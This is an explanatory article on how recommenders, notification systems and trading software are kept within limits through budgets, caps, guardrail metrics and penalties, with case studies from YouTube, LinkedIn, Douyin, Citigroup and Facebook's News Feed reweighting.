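# How production machine learning systems are kept within limits: budgets, caps and guardrail metrics in recommenders, advertising and trading

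## What it means to bound an optimization target

An optimizing system is software that compares its options and picks the one that makes some number, called its objective, as large or as small as possible. A video site's recommender scores the videos it could show a visitor and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top of the page. A trading program works out how much of a large order to sell in the next minute. Many such systems use machine learning to predict how each option will score. Others, including several trading programs that have caused expensive accidents, follow fixed rules that engineers wrote by hand.

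A production system can make too many choices for people to check one at a time. *Neural Optimization with Adaptive Heuristics for Intelligent Marketing System* (2024) describes how LinkedIn decides which marketing emails to send. With 10 to 100 million members and hundreds of campaigns, the problem has tens of billions of variables, one for each pairing of a member with a campaign. Companies therefore set budgets, caps and thresholds beforehand to limit what the system may do as it optimizes its objective.

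### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Software can only maximize what it can measure, and what an operator wants, such as a satisfied viewer, can rarely be measured when the system makes a choice. Engineers therefore use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. Recommenders mostly learn from clicks, views and other engagement, on the assumption that behavior reveals what people want or value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls this assumption imperfect because these signals disproportionately record fast, reactive behavior.

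Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to get worse once somebody optimizes it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how Marilyn Strathern later generalized his point into its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

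YouTube, for example, says it learned in 2011 that a click did not mean the person watched the video. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights would click on a promising thumbnail and find a fan talking about the match. The company's engineers later wrote, in a paper quoted by Tubefilter (2017), that ranking by click-through rate "often promotes deceptive videos". In 2012 YouTube added watch time to the system, and views immediately fell 20%. Watch time was also flawed, because people regret some of the hours they spend watching, and YouTube later surveyed viewers about which videos they had found valuable.

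Each replacement was still a proxy, which is the main reason to put limits on it. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes a push-notification system with a daily cap per user, and notes that the cap would be unnecessary if the sending policy were optimal for the true business objective. Other limits, such as an advertiser's $1,000 budget, apply however good the objective is.

### Kinds of limit

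A constraint is a condition that every allowed choice must meet, however much the choice would improve the objective. Most of the other terms name kinds of constraint. A budget limits a total over a period, such as dollars per day. A rate limit restricts how often something may happen. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) expects algorithmic trading firms to cap the number of messages they send to an exchange and throttle repeated automated execution, as well as limit the price, value and volume of orders (February 2026 briefing, available from the Dutch regulator AFM).

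A guardrail metric is a measure that a change to the system must not worsen by more than a stated amount, even if the objective improves. Companies usually check guardrails in an A/B test, an experiment that compares a random group of users who get the change with a group who don't. An automatic stop halts the system, or a whole part of it, when a reading crosses a threshold. In trading, ESMA distinguishes blocks on individual orders from the measures that can follow real-time monitoring, such as withdrawing from a market or using a "kill functionality".

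Any of these limits can be hard, meaning it stops the action and the person or system acting cannot override it, or soft, meaning it warns or allows an override. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup's London trading arm describes an order system with both kinds, in which a trader could click past a soft block but not a hard one. In its briefing, ESMA adds that a trader should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the blocked order into smaller ones. A cap of €1 million per order still allows €100 million in total if the system may send a hundred such orders, so ESMA asks firms to check the running total as well as each smaller order.

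The word "budget" can refer to either kind of limit. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* describes "alerts-only" budgets, which trigger emails when costs pass chosen thresholds. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a version that pauses chosen services once estimated costs exceed the budgeted amount. Spending can still exceed this cap because cost reports arrive late. Google Cloud charges customers for any overrun and advises them to set the cap slightly below their absolute limit. An administrator with permission to change billing settings can also lift the cap manually, so it is a hard limit only for a program that lacks that permission.

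A hard limit is binding when it changes what the system does, and slack when it is set too far above normal use to have any effect. Citigroup's order system had a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock within a basket of shares. The firm cut the limit to $250 million after an erroneous order in 2022, and the Prudential Regulation Authority cited the original figure as badly calibrated. A cap meant to catch typing errors should be slack on ordinary days but begin to bind at the size of a plausible mistake.

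### Where a limit can sit

Engineers can put a limit inside the scoring formula, for instance by subtracting points for each complaint they expect a video to cause. This doesn't strictly forbid anything, because enough engagement can outweigh any number of complaints.

A production system can also check each action before it takes effect. *Should I send this notification?* describes a system that first looks up whether a user has already received the day's allowance of messages. It ranks the candidate messages and decides whether to send one only if some of the allowance is left. Once the allowance is used up, the system doesn't score any messages, so a high score can't override the limit.

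A third place to set a limit is the decision to release a change. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi describes a new title layout on Microsoft's Bing search engine that raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, without significantly hurting key measures of user experience. The experiment also triggered an alarm because revenue was too high, which usually points to a bug such as double billing. Such checks control which version of a system runs, but not the individual choices that version makes afterwards.

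Finally, a limit can sit outside the system, under someone else's control. In May 2018 a Citigroup desk tried to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected the orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit, which Citigroup's own software did not check at the time. Staff split the purchase in two and got the first part through, but did not notice the rejected sale until the closing auction had ended. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the unmatched purchase moved the price and cost the firm $2.7 million. The exchange's limit worked as designed, but it helped cause the loss by stopping one half of a paired trade.

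### A weight compared with a limit

A penalty in the formula and a constraint can lead to different choices. Suppose a recommender can choose option A, with engagement of 10 and 2 complaints, or option B, with engagement of 16 and 5 complaints. With a penalty of one point per complaint, A scores 8 and B scores 11, so the recommender chooses B. With a constraint of at most 3 complaints, B is ruled out and the recommender chooses A.

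An engineer could get the same result by raising the weight on complaints, since A outscores B once each complaint subtracts more than 2 points. But a higher weight still doesn't limit the number of complaints. At a weight of 3, a new option with engagement of 50 and 12 complaints would score 14 and beat both.

There are also options that no weight will ever select. Add option C, with engagement of 11 and 3 complaints.

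| Option | Engagement | Complaints | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 3 | Within a limit of 3 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 | yes |
| B | 16 | 5 | 11 | 1 | no |
| C | 11 | 3 | 8 | 2 | yes |

C is the best choice under the limit, but no weight makes it the winner under a weighted sum. B wins at every weight below 2, and A wins at every weight above 2. At exactly 2, A and B tie with 6 points, and C has 5.

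Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same thing for the continuous problem of minimizing cos *x*, for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below some level between 0 and 1. If sin *x* is instead added to the objective as a weighted penalty, any weight below 1 drives *x* to π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 drives *x* to 0, which keeps sin *x* below the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos *x*. No weight reaches the correct answer, which lies between these two points.

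They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target, though they concede that a finer search might well have found one that did. Another method adjusts the weight during training, raising it while the model breaks the limit and lowering it when the model has room to spare. It hit the target at 15 of 20 settings and reached 84% accuracy at those settings, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight.

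Their point about accountability matters more for companies. If someone raises a limit from 3 complaints to 5, colleagues can see that a requirement has been relaxed, but they may mistake lowering a weight from 3 to 1, which also relaxes it, for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues still think a weight describes the problem better when a quantity has no natural threshold. They also warn that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and break it in use.

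### The shadow price

A cap on a total is hard to apply in a large system because whether to send one message depends on all the others competing for a place under the cap. Large systems are easier to run when they can decide on each message separately.

Suppose a system can send at most three of five messages, whose predicted values are 9, 7, 4, 2 and 1. The best choice is to send the first three, for a total of 20. The system can make this choice without comparing the messages with each other, by sending every message with a predicted value above 3. Any threshold between 2 and 4 gives the same result.

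The shadow price of a limit is how much the objective would gain if the operator loosened the limit by one unit. Here a fourth send would add 2 to the objective and removing one would reduce it by 4, so any threshold between 2 and 4 supports the same choice. With millions of messages, the two figures are nearly equal, and the shadow price is effectively a single number. If the limit were five or more, every message would go out and the shadow price would be zero, which indicates that the limit is slack. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* describe the shadow price of a raw material as what a firm would pay for one more unit of it. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a large value marks "an expensive bottleneck". The shadow price also measures how much somebody stands to gain by getting around the limit.

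Real notification systems work this way. In *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022), the system enforces a cap on total sends by using the same score threshold for all users. The score combines the extra visits it expects from a notification with the chance of a click. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a larger version, with caps per user and per channel, quotas per campaign and one overall budget. Assigning a weight to each shared limit lets the software again decide roughly user by user.

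The threshold is a weight, a penalty of 3 points per send, and it enforces the cap only while the predictions keep their usual spread. If tomorrow's five messages are worth 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, a threshold of 3 lets all of them through. The operator has to keep recomputing the threshold or count the sends directly. Recomputing is hard because, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* notes, estimates of long-term value can shift once a new policy changes what people see.

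### What a limit leaves alone

A constrained system still maximizes within its limits. Bariya (2026) points out in *Duality in Optimization* that the solution to complex real problems typically lies on the boundary, where at least one constraint is active. An operator who allows three complaints should therefore expect close to three. The notification cap reduces how many messages go out, but the system still picks the three with the highest predicted value, and if the prediction favors misleading headlines, those three will be misleading.

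Restricting what a system may use is thus different from restricting how hard it optimizes. The second matters because, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues, the harder a process optimizes a proxy, the more it selects cases where the gap between proxy and goal is large, until the gap outweighs the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that this does not always happen. It writes the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy, and the outcome depends on how the discrepancy behaves. As optimization continues, the goal falls to its minimum in the strong case and rises to its maximum along with the proxy in the benign case. An operator seldom knows in advance which case applies. Researchers have made formal proposals for restraining the optimization itself, but companies mostly limit spending, volume, speed and side effects.

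How much protection such a limit gives depends on what quantity it restricts, who enforces it, whether it was binding when something went wrong, and whether it stopped the action or only reported it.

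## YouTube and LinkedIn: limits inside ranking and notification systems

YouTube automatically adjusts its ranking formula so that certain averages, measured over many recommendations, stay above a minimum. LinkedIn limits how many emails and notifications it sends and how many unsubscribes it expects them to cause.

### From predictions to a ranking score

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages of a large video recommender. The software first picks a short list of candidates from the whole catalogue. A model then predicts several things about each candidate, such as whether the viewer will click on it and how long they will watch. The ranking stage combines these predictions into one score and sorts the candidates by it. A last stage adjusts the order for goals that depend on the whole list, such as variety.

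The simplest way to combine predictions is to multiply each one by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a click counts for 10 points and each expected minute of watching for 1. A video with a 40% chance of a click and 3 expected minutes scores 7, and a video with a 20% chance and 6 minutes scores 8, so the second ranks higher. If engineers raise the weight on clicks to 20, the scores become 11 and 10, and the first ranks higher. According to Wu and colleagues, Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video app Kuaishou all use hand-designed formulas and search for good weights automatically. The search gets harder as they add more weights.

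YouTube replaced its hand-designed formula with a small model that learns from viewers' behavior. The model estimates how much more long-term satisfaction to expect if a viewer clicks on a video than if they leave the list without clicking. Leaving also has some value, because people often come back through another page. When engineers set that value to zero in an experiment, satisfaction credited to the page they were testing rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%.

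YouTube also tried to protect secondary measures, at first by giving them fixed weights in the ranking score. These weights stopped working when engineers changed other parts of the system, because a weight's effect depends on the other terms in the score. If a new model spreads its satisfaction predictions over a wider range, for example, the same bonus for a secondary measure changes fewer rankings. One change to the model's architecture moved a secondary measure by 13.15% under fixed weights, but by only 1.46% when YouTube updated the weights automatically.

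### How YouTube finds the weights

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe a later method, Automated Constraint Targeting. Engineers choose a primary metric and several secondary metrics, and set a floor for each secondary metric. Each one also gets a weight in the ranking formula. If *W* is the full set of weights, *S*ᵢ(*W*) is the value that secondary metric *i* would take if YouTube ranked videos with those weights, and *ε*ᵢ is its floor. The problem is to

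minimize *w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ², subject to *S*ᵢ(*W*) ≥ *ε*ᵢ for every *i*.

This problem leaves out the primary metric because YouTube's original ranking already aims at it. Setting every weight to zero gives that original ranking, so the smallest weights that meet the floors should change it least. If the original ranking already meets the floor for a metric, that metric's weight is zero.

Engineers can't test every possible *W* on viewers, so they estimate *S*ᵢ(*W*) from past data. Ordinary logs would be misleading because they mostly record what happened to videos that the existing formula ranked highly. In a small fraction of requests, YouTube therefore picks two random candidates from the short list and shows them in prominent positions.

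Each metric needs a version that applies to a single video. For likes per video shown, for example, that version is whether the viewer liked the video. For any proposed weights, the software rescores both videos in each pair and picks the higher-scoring one as the winner. It then estimates *S*ᵢ(*W*) by averaging the single-video metric over all the winners.

The software then tries a grid of possible weights, discards those whose estimates fall below a floor, and keeps the smallest of the rest. A full grid quickly becomes too large. With 20 values per weight, two weights give 400 combinations and five give 3.2 million. ACT can search small groups of related weights together, but in production YouTube tunes one weight at a time. Chang and colleagues justify this by noting that the metrics are only weakly correlated. When they reversed the tuning order of two metrics, the first metric got the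 same weight.

Finally, the software exports the new formula to the live system and repeats the process on a regular schedule, such as daily. Every experimental version of the recommender also gets its own weights. Otherwise a new model could appear to improve satisfaction when the gain came only from worsening one of the secondary metrics, and engineers would have to retune each experiment by hand to find out.

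### An example with four pairs

Suppose YouTube wanted at least half of the winning videos to be educational. Each of the four pairs below has one video that is educational and one that isn't, with a predicted satisfaction score for each. The ranking formula adds *w* points to the educational video's score.

| Pair | Educational video | Other video | Winner at *w* = 0 | Winner at *w* = 2 | Winner at *w* = 4 |
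|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | other | other | educational |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | educational | educational | educational |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | other | educational | educational |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | other | other | other |
| Educational share | | | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Weights of 2 and 4 meet the floor, but 0 does not, so the software chooses 2. This lowers the winners' average predicted satisfaction from 7.5 to 7.25. A weight of 4 would have lowered it to 6.5.

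Suppose a new model predicts 2 more points of satisfaction for the other video in pairs 1 and 3. At the old weight of 2, the educational video wins only in pair 2, and the share drops back to 25%. A fixed weight would leave the share at 25%, but ACT runs the search again and raises the weight to 4, which brings the share back to 50%.

The floor applies only to the average, so the method still allows YouTube to recommend the other video in pair 4, which wins at every weight in the table.

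### How close YouTube came to the floor

To test ACT, engineers changed the production model in a way they knew would reduce a secondary metric. They then ran the altered model on live traffic, once with a fixed weight and once with ACT. The first metric, which measures a property of the videos, fell by 13.40% with the fixed weight and by 2.25% with ACT.

ACT therefore recovered about five-sixths of the drop, but didn't restore the metric to its production level. The remaining shortfall is nearly three times the 0.8% change that routine retraining typically causes. It is also statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.18% to 2.32%.

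The second metric, which concerns the mix of video formats, is harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues say that ACT counteracted drops in both metrics, but they report that this one rose by 0.39% with the fixed weight and by 0.03% with ACT. The plus sign may be a mistake. If the rise was real, the metric was not at risk of falling below its floor, and ACT removed most of the gain. That would fit the method, since the smallest weight that meets a floor keeps the metric only slightly above it.

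The team also compared its offline estimates for the first metric with the changes it had measured in 100 past A/B tests. The correlation was 0.82, so the estimates account for about two-thirds of the variation in the live results (0.82² ≈ 0.67). But a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. Estimates that were always twice the true change would correlate perfectly with it, and weights chosen from them would fall short of the floor every time.

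Chang and colleagues don't explain the shortfall, but the pairs themselves could cause such an error. In a pair, a video has to outscore only one random rival, whereas in the live ranking it has to outscore most of the short list to be seen. Whatever the cause, ACT checks whether its offline estimate, rather than the live metric, meets the floor, so it can export weights that pass the check and still miss the floor in use.

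### LinkedIn's limits on email

A notification system has to decide whether to send anything, as well as what to send. By 2015 LinkedIn was sending so much email that it acknowledged being a target of jokes on late-night talk shows, The Independent reported. The company cut its emails by 40%, partly by replacing separate connection requests with a weekly digest, and said complaints had halved. Digital Trends later reported that email volume had halved and complaints had fallen by 65%.

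Complaints per email sent were also down, by about 17% at first and later by 30%, which suggests that LinkedIn had mostly removed emails that people minded more than average. These figures cover everything LinkedIn changed, including the digests, so they can't be credited to an algorithm.

*Email Volume Optimization at LinkedIn* (2016) describes LinkedIn's algorithm for limiting email. According to *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control* (2020), the objective was to send as few emails as possible while keeping good responses above one threshold and bad responses below another. Two of the LinkedIn engineers, Gupta and Liang, also patented a version of the idea in *Active user message diet* (2020). It uses one model to predict whether a set of messages will make a member active on the site, and another to predict how many complaints (unsubscribes or spam reports) the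 set will cause. The software looks for the smallest set that reaches the activity target without too many complaints.

This design makes engagement a constraint instead of the objective. Suppose five messages would produce 9, 7, 4, 2 and 1 visits. A cap of three allows the first three messages, but a system that minimizes messages subject to a target of 15 visits sends only the first two. Visits beyond the target don't improve its objective, so this formulation limits the optimization itself, which a cap doesn't do.

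LinkedIn's notification work later used a more familiar method, capping total sends with a single score threshold. In *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis*, that threshold is the shadow price of a send, and a requirement for more clicks sets the weight on the predicted chance of a click. Suppose the weight is 0.5 visits per click and the threshold is 0.2 visits. A notification that is expected to add 0.1 visits and has a 30% chance of a click scores 0.25, so the system sends it. With a 10% chance of a click, it would score 0.15 and the system would hold it back.

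A cap on total messages works only if one system counts them all. If ten product teams each limit themselves to three emails a week, a member can still receive thirty. LinkedIn put its emails and notifications under one system, Air Traffic Controller, and The Next Web's *LinkedIn is working harder to send you less email* (2015) reported that it would add daily and monthly limits on emails. Changji Shi, a LinkedIn engineer quoted by Social Media Today, said that people who get too many notifications complain, turn them off and use the app less.

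### Holding the sending rate steady

According to Meta (2022), Instagram's system sent a notification whenever its predicted effect exceeded a fixed threshold. The predictions shifted from time to time, which changed the share of notifications sent.

Instagram's solution was to convert each score into its rank among all scores. To send 20% of candidates, the system sends those that score higher than 80% of the others. If a new model doubles every prediction, the ranks stay the same and so does the sending rate. However, the system still sends 20% on a day when all the candidates are poor, whereas a fixed threshold would keep the same standard of quality and send fewer.

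The neighborhood network Nextdoor gives each user a weekly notification budget for each channel, for example five push notifications. Waiting until the end of the week would let the system send the best five, but neighborhood news goes stale, so it decides on each notification as it comes up. It uses the model's scores to estimate what threshold would use up the budget. If the threshold is too low, the budget runs out early in the week, and if it is too high, some of the budget goes unused.

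### Counted limits and predicted limits

*BanditLP* (Nguyen, Zelditch and colleagues, 2026) describes the system LinkedIn now uses to plan its marketing emails. Each week's plan maximizes expected revenue, calculated as the chance that a member buys something multiplied by the long-term value of the purchase. The plan must respect a ceiling on total unsubscriptions and a maximum number of emails per member, as in *Neural Optimization with Adaptive Heuristics for Intelligent Marketing System*. It must also include a minimum number of emails for business products and a minimum for consumer products.

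LinkedIn can check the maximum per member by counting emails before it sends them, but the ceiling on unsubscriptions depends on a prediction. Suppose the limit is 1,000 unsubscriptions and the model predicts that each email has a 0.1% chance of causing one, so the system can plan a million emails. If the true chance is 0.2%, about 2,000 people will unsubscribe, even though the plan met the limit according to the model's predictions. The optimization can make such errors worse because it is more likely to select emails whose risk the model has underestimated.

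Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat accurate probabilities as critical. Unsubscriptions are extremely rare, and the training data leaves out many of the cases where nothing happened, so the raw predictions need correcting before the planner uses them. In their simulations, a version without constraints earned the most reward but kept breaking the limits. A version with constraints also broke the overall limit, because it used a simple linear model to predict the amounts counted against the limits, and the true relationship was not linear.

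In a seven-week A/B test, the new system raised revenue by 3.08% and reduced the unsubscription rate by 1.51%. The revenue estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.17% to 5.99%. Both the old and new systems optimized under constraints, so the limits didn't produce these gains. The difference was that the new system sometimes sent emails it was unsure about to learn from the responses.

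### Replacing a cap with a penalty

Two recent notification systems rely more on penalties than on caps. In *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide whether LinkedIn should send a notification as a push alert, show it only as a badge on the app icon, or hold it back. The training reward counts predicted clicks and actual visits, minus a penalty for notification volume. In a week-long test on 2% of users, visits rose by 0.72% and notification volume fell by 1.68% compared with the previous system.

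The guardrail in that test was the click-through rate, which didn't change significantly. It had been useful during development, when a basic version of the model raised visits by 0.51% but lowered the click-through rate by 0.66%. A later refinement raised the rate by 0.43%. But clicks are a weak measure of whether people are tired of notifications, because a misleading alert can get a click from an annoyed person, as deceptive thumbnails did on YouTube.

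Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, previously planned each user's notifications a day ahead, under a budget for the whole platform. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement without a fixed budget. After each decision, one model chooses when to consider the user next, and at that time another model decides whether to send a notification. The training rewards activity and subtracts a penalty for negative responses. Engineers can change the weight on that penalty without retraining the models.

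Two hard limits remain. The system can't consider another notification for a fixed time after it sends one or after the user opens the app. These gaps last only minutes and are meant to stop extreme cases. A 20-minute gap, for example, would still allow 72 notifications a day, so it would make no difference for nearly all users.

In a 14-day test, the new system increased the number of days on which people used Douyin by 0.28% and reduced the number of users who revoked its permission to send notifications by 1.91%. Notifications less than 20 minutes apart became 36% less common. Zhang and colleagues also report that an improvement to the second model cut the share of users who got more than 30 notifications a day by 9.3%, which still left most of that group above 30.

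Douyin did better without the budget on the measures it reports. The old budget limited the platform's total but guaranteed nothing to individual users, so they lost less protection than the change might suggest. But their protection now depends on how well the models predict annoyance and how heavily the company weighs it. A daily maximum per person would apply even if the predictions and the weighting were both wrong.

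### Who chooses the floors

ACT takes its floors as inputs, and Chang and colleagues don't explain how YouTube chooses them. In their tests, they measure success by how close a metric stays to its level in the production system. A floor at that level keeps the metric from getting worse, but setting it there assumes that the present level is good enough.

A fixed floor would reveal losses that accumulate over successive launches, which engineers would miss if they reset the floor to match each new version. If each launch fell short of a reset floor by 2.25%, ten launches would lower the metric by about 20%. Ordinary launches should fall short by much less, because the model in the test was built to cause an unusually large drop.

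LinkedIn's limits serve several interests. Nguyen and colleagues want a low unsubscription rate because it preserves the company's long-term reach. The minimum numbers of emails protect product lines from each other, and can force the system to send messages members don't want. The maximum per member seems the most protective of recipients, though companies can also tune it for engagement. *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* (2019) describes how LinkedIn introduced a hard daily cap on notifications to avoid overwhelming people. LinkedIn's engineers then used machine learning to choose a different cap for each member and judged the result by engagement metrics, which improved.

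Douyin's engineers made a similar choice about how often the system should consider sending a notification. They spaced these checks minutes apart because active days fell sharply once the average gap reached an hour. Users had no direct part in that decision, although some might have preferred the longer gap.

### Harms that no metric records

People can set their own limits by changing their notification settings, and companies count some of these choices as signs of harm. But changing the settings can take a lot of work. *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of privacy and safety settings for teenagers, counted the clicks needed to manage notifications inside four apps. It took 83 clicks across 22 screens on Instagram, 40 clicks on TikTok, 27 on Snapchat and 16 on YouTube. Many types of notification were on by default. One participant who reached Instagram's settings said "I usually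 don't touch it" and left them unchanged.

A system that counts only opt-outs would record no harm to that person, even if the notifications bothered them. The count also depends on how the settings are designed. A company could lower it by making opting out harder, and its optimizer would then send more notifications. Douyin counts people who revoke the app's notification permission altogether. That is a stronger step than switching off one type of alert, and someone who is tired of promotions but wants messages from friends may never take it.

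Other harms build up over time and can't be traced to one message or video. Nguyen and colleagues assume that marketing emails don't affect each other, so their system estimates the risk of each email separately and adds the results. If a fifth email in a week is more annoying because of the four before it, that total underestimates the risk. *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control* describes a system that instead chooses how many emails each person gets and predicts their combined effect.

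ACT has the same difficulty with videos, since every metric needs a version that applies to a single video. That works for whether a viewer liked a video, but not for whether they stayed up two hours later than they meant to, because no single video in the sequence caused it.

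## Facebook: reweighting the News Feed from 2018 onward

In January 2018 Facebook, the company now called Meta, changed the objective of its News Feed, the personalized list of posts people see when they open the app. The new objective was a points total called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in which comments and emotional reactions count for more than likes. Employees soon found that the change also helped angry and misleading posts, and they proposed a series of limits over the next few years.

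Most of what outsiders know about the News Feed reweighting comes from the Facebook Papers, internal documents that the former product manager Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, put the number of documents at more than 1,300. A former employee interviewed in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* warned that many are off-the-cuff posts by people who had no part in the decisions they discussed. Launch notices and notes of executives' decisions therefore deserve more weight than comment threads.

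### A new objective

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, and presented this as a sacrifice. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

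Facebook settled on the points in just over a month, according to an internal note that Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* for CNN. It based them partly on a survey that asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and partly on an experiment that gave some posts extra likes or comments. Facebook used the experiment's results to predict how many more posts the recipients would write. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested the scale at various strengths before launch, and that its earlier ranking had also counted likes, comments and shares.

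In the note, a like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", earned 5, as did a reshare without added text. A reply to an event invitation earned 15, though Hagey and Horwitz report 5 or 30 depending on the kind of reply. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment could qualify as significant by containing at least five different words or word fragments. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

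Suppose one person posts a family photo and another posts an article attacking a politician.

| Interaction | Points each | Photo: number | Photo: points | Article: number | Article: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4 | 20 | 12 | 60 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 60 | 10 | 300 |
| Total | | 66 | 140 | 40 | 410 |

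The article gets fewer interactions than the photo but almost three times as many points. It would still outscore the photo, 205 to 140, if everyone who responded to it belonged to the same group as its author and the photo's audience were all close friends. It would score lower only if the people arguing under it were strangers to the author, which would cut its score to 123.

Like YouTube, Facebook ranks posts by combining predicted responses with many other signals. The points for a comment don't depend on whether it is friendly or hostile, so an insult could add as much to a post's score as a condolence of the same length.

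### What employees found

In tests from August 2018, the new objective had the effect on engagement that Facebook wanted, slowing the fall in comments and mostly improving the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a November 2019 research note that recorded an increase in time spent looking at the feed.

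Within the year, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained in an email to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on animals struggled. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change and so had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's own research supported his complaint. An analysis in November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains.

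Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted too. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Politics might have grown nastier anyway, and Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. However, several parties across Europe described the same incentive to post negative content, and Facebook's data scientists separately concluded that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

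### The angry reaction

Before the 2018 change, Facebook had already made every emoji reaction worth five likes. According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, The Washington Post, 2021), an employee warned at the time that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Zuckerberg once suggested in a public comment that people use the angry face to show they disliked something, although this would make Facebook show them more of it.

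Facebook cut the value of every reaction to four points in 2018. The next year, its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed reducing "angry", "wow" and "haha" to the value of a like or to nothing, but the company decided at the last minute not to make the change worldwide. One employee later explained that "the voice of caution won out" by not treating some emotions as better than others. A serious argument for this caution was that angry posts can matter to people protesting against corrupt governments.

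In 2020 Facebook lowered all the reactions to 1.5 points, and in September it cut "angry" to zero. Metz quotes a planning document from that July in which employees asked the communications team whether zero or half a point would be "more externally defendable".

Company data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not change. Activity may have stayed the same because angry reactions were rare. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for "love" and 63 billion for likes, so the points lost were a small part of the total.

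Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the Post's framing, arguing that important details came too late in the article. All five new reactions initially got the same weight, so Facebook had not singled out anger. Still, Facebook took about three years after the first warning to remove the angry weight. Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever told the Post that the company was still working to identify and reduce the distribution of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

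Cutting the angry reaction's weight also left most of the incentive in place. If all 12 reactions to the article in the table were angry, its score would fall from 410 to 350, because the ten comments would still earn 300 points. People could also game the comments, since a comment containing only a full stop earned 15 points until the September 2020 changes.

### Limits on predicted reshares

Reshares were harder to limit because doing so risked lowering the objective itself. Facebook's formula included a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it again. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of resharing a post, and the reshare would draw four significant comments. At 30 points each, those future comments are worth 12 points on average (0.1 × 4 × 30), so the post could rank highly even for a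 viewer who does not want to comment on it.

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Staff later focused on the downstream term. In early tests, reducing it for political and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted that change in the spring of 2020. Rosen (2021), then Facebook's vice president of integrity, wrote in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the company began phasing out downstream models slightly earlier, in late 2019, for content about politics or social issues, and that the change was still in place in October 2021.

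The integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of posts, wanted to extend the change to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, presented the idea to Zuckerberg and described his response in an April 2020 memo. He was open to testing it, but, she wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That condition made engagement, the system's objective, a guardrail metric for a safety change, whereas guardrails normally protect other things from the pursuit of the objective. A fix could go ahead only if it barely reduced engagement, however much false content it removed. Facebook had already accepted the change more narrowly, including in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

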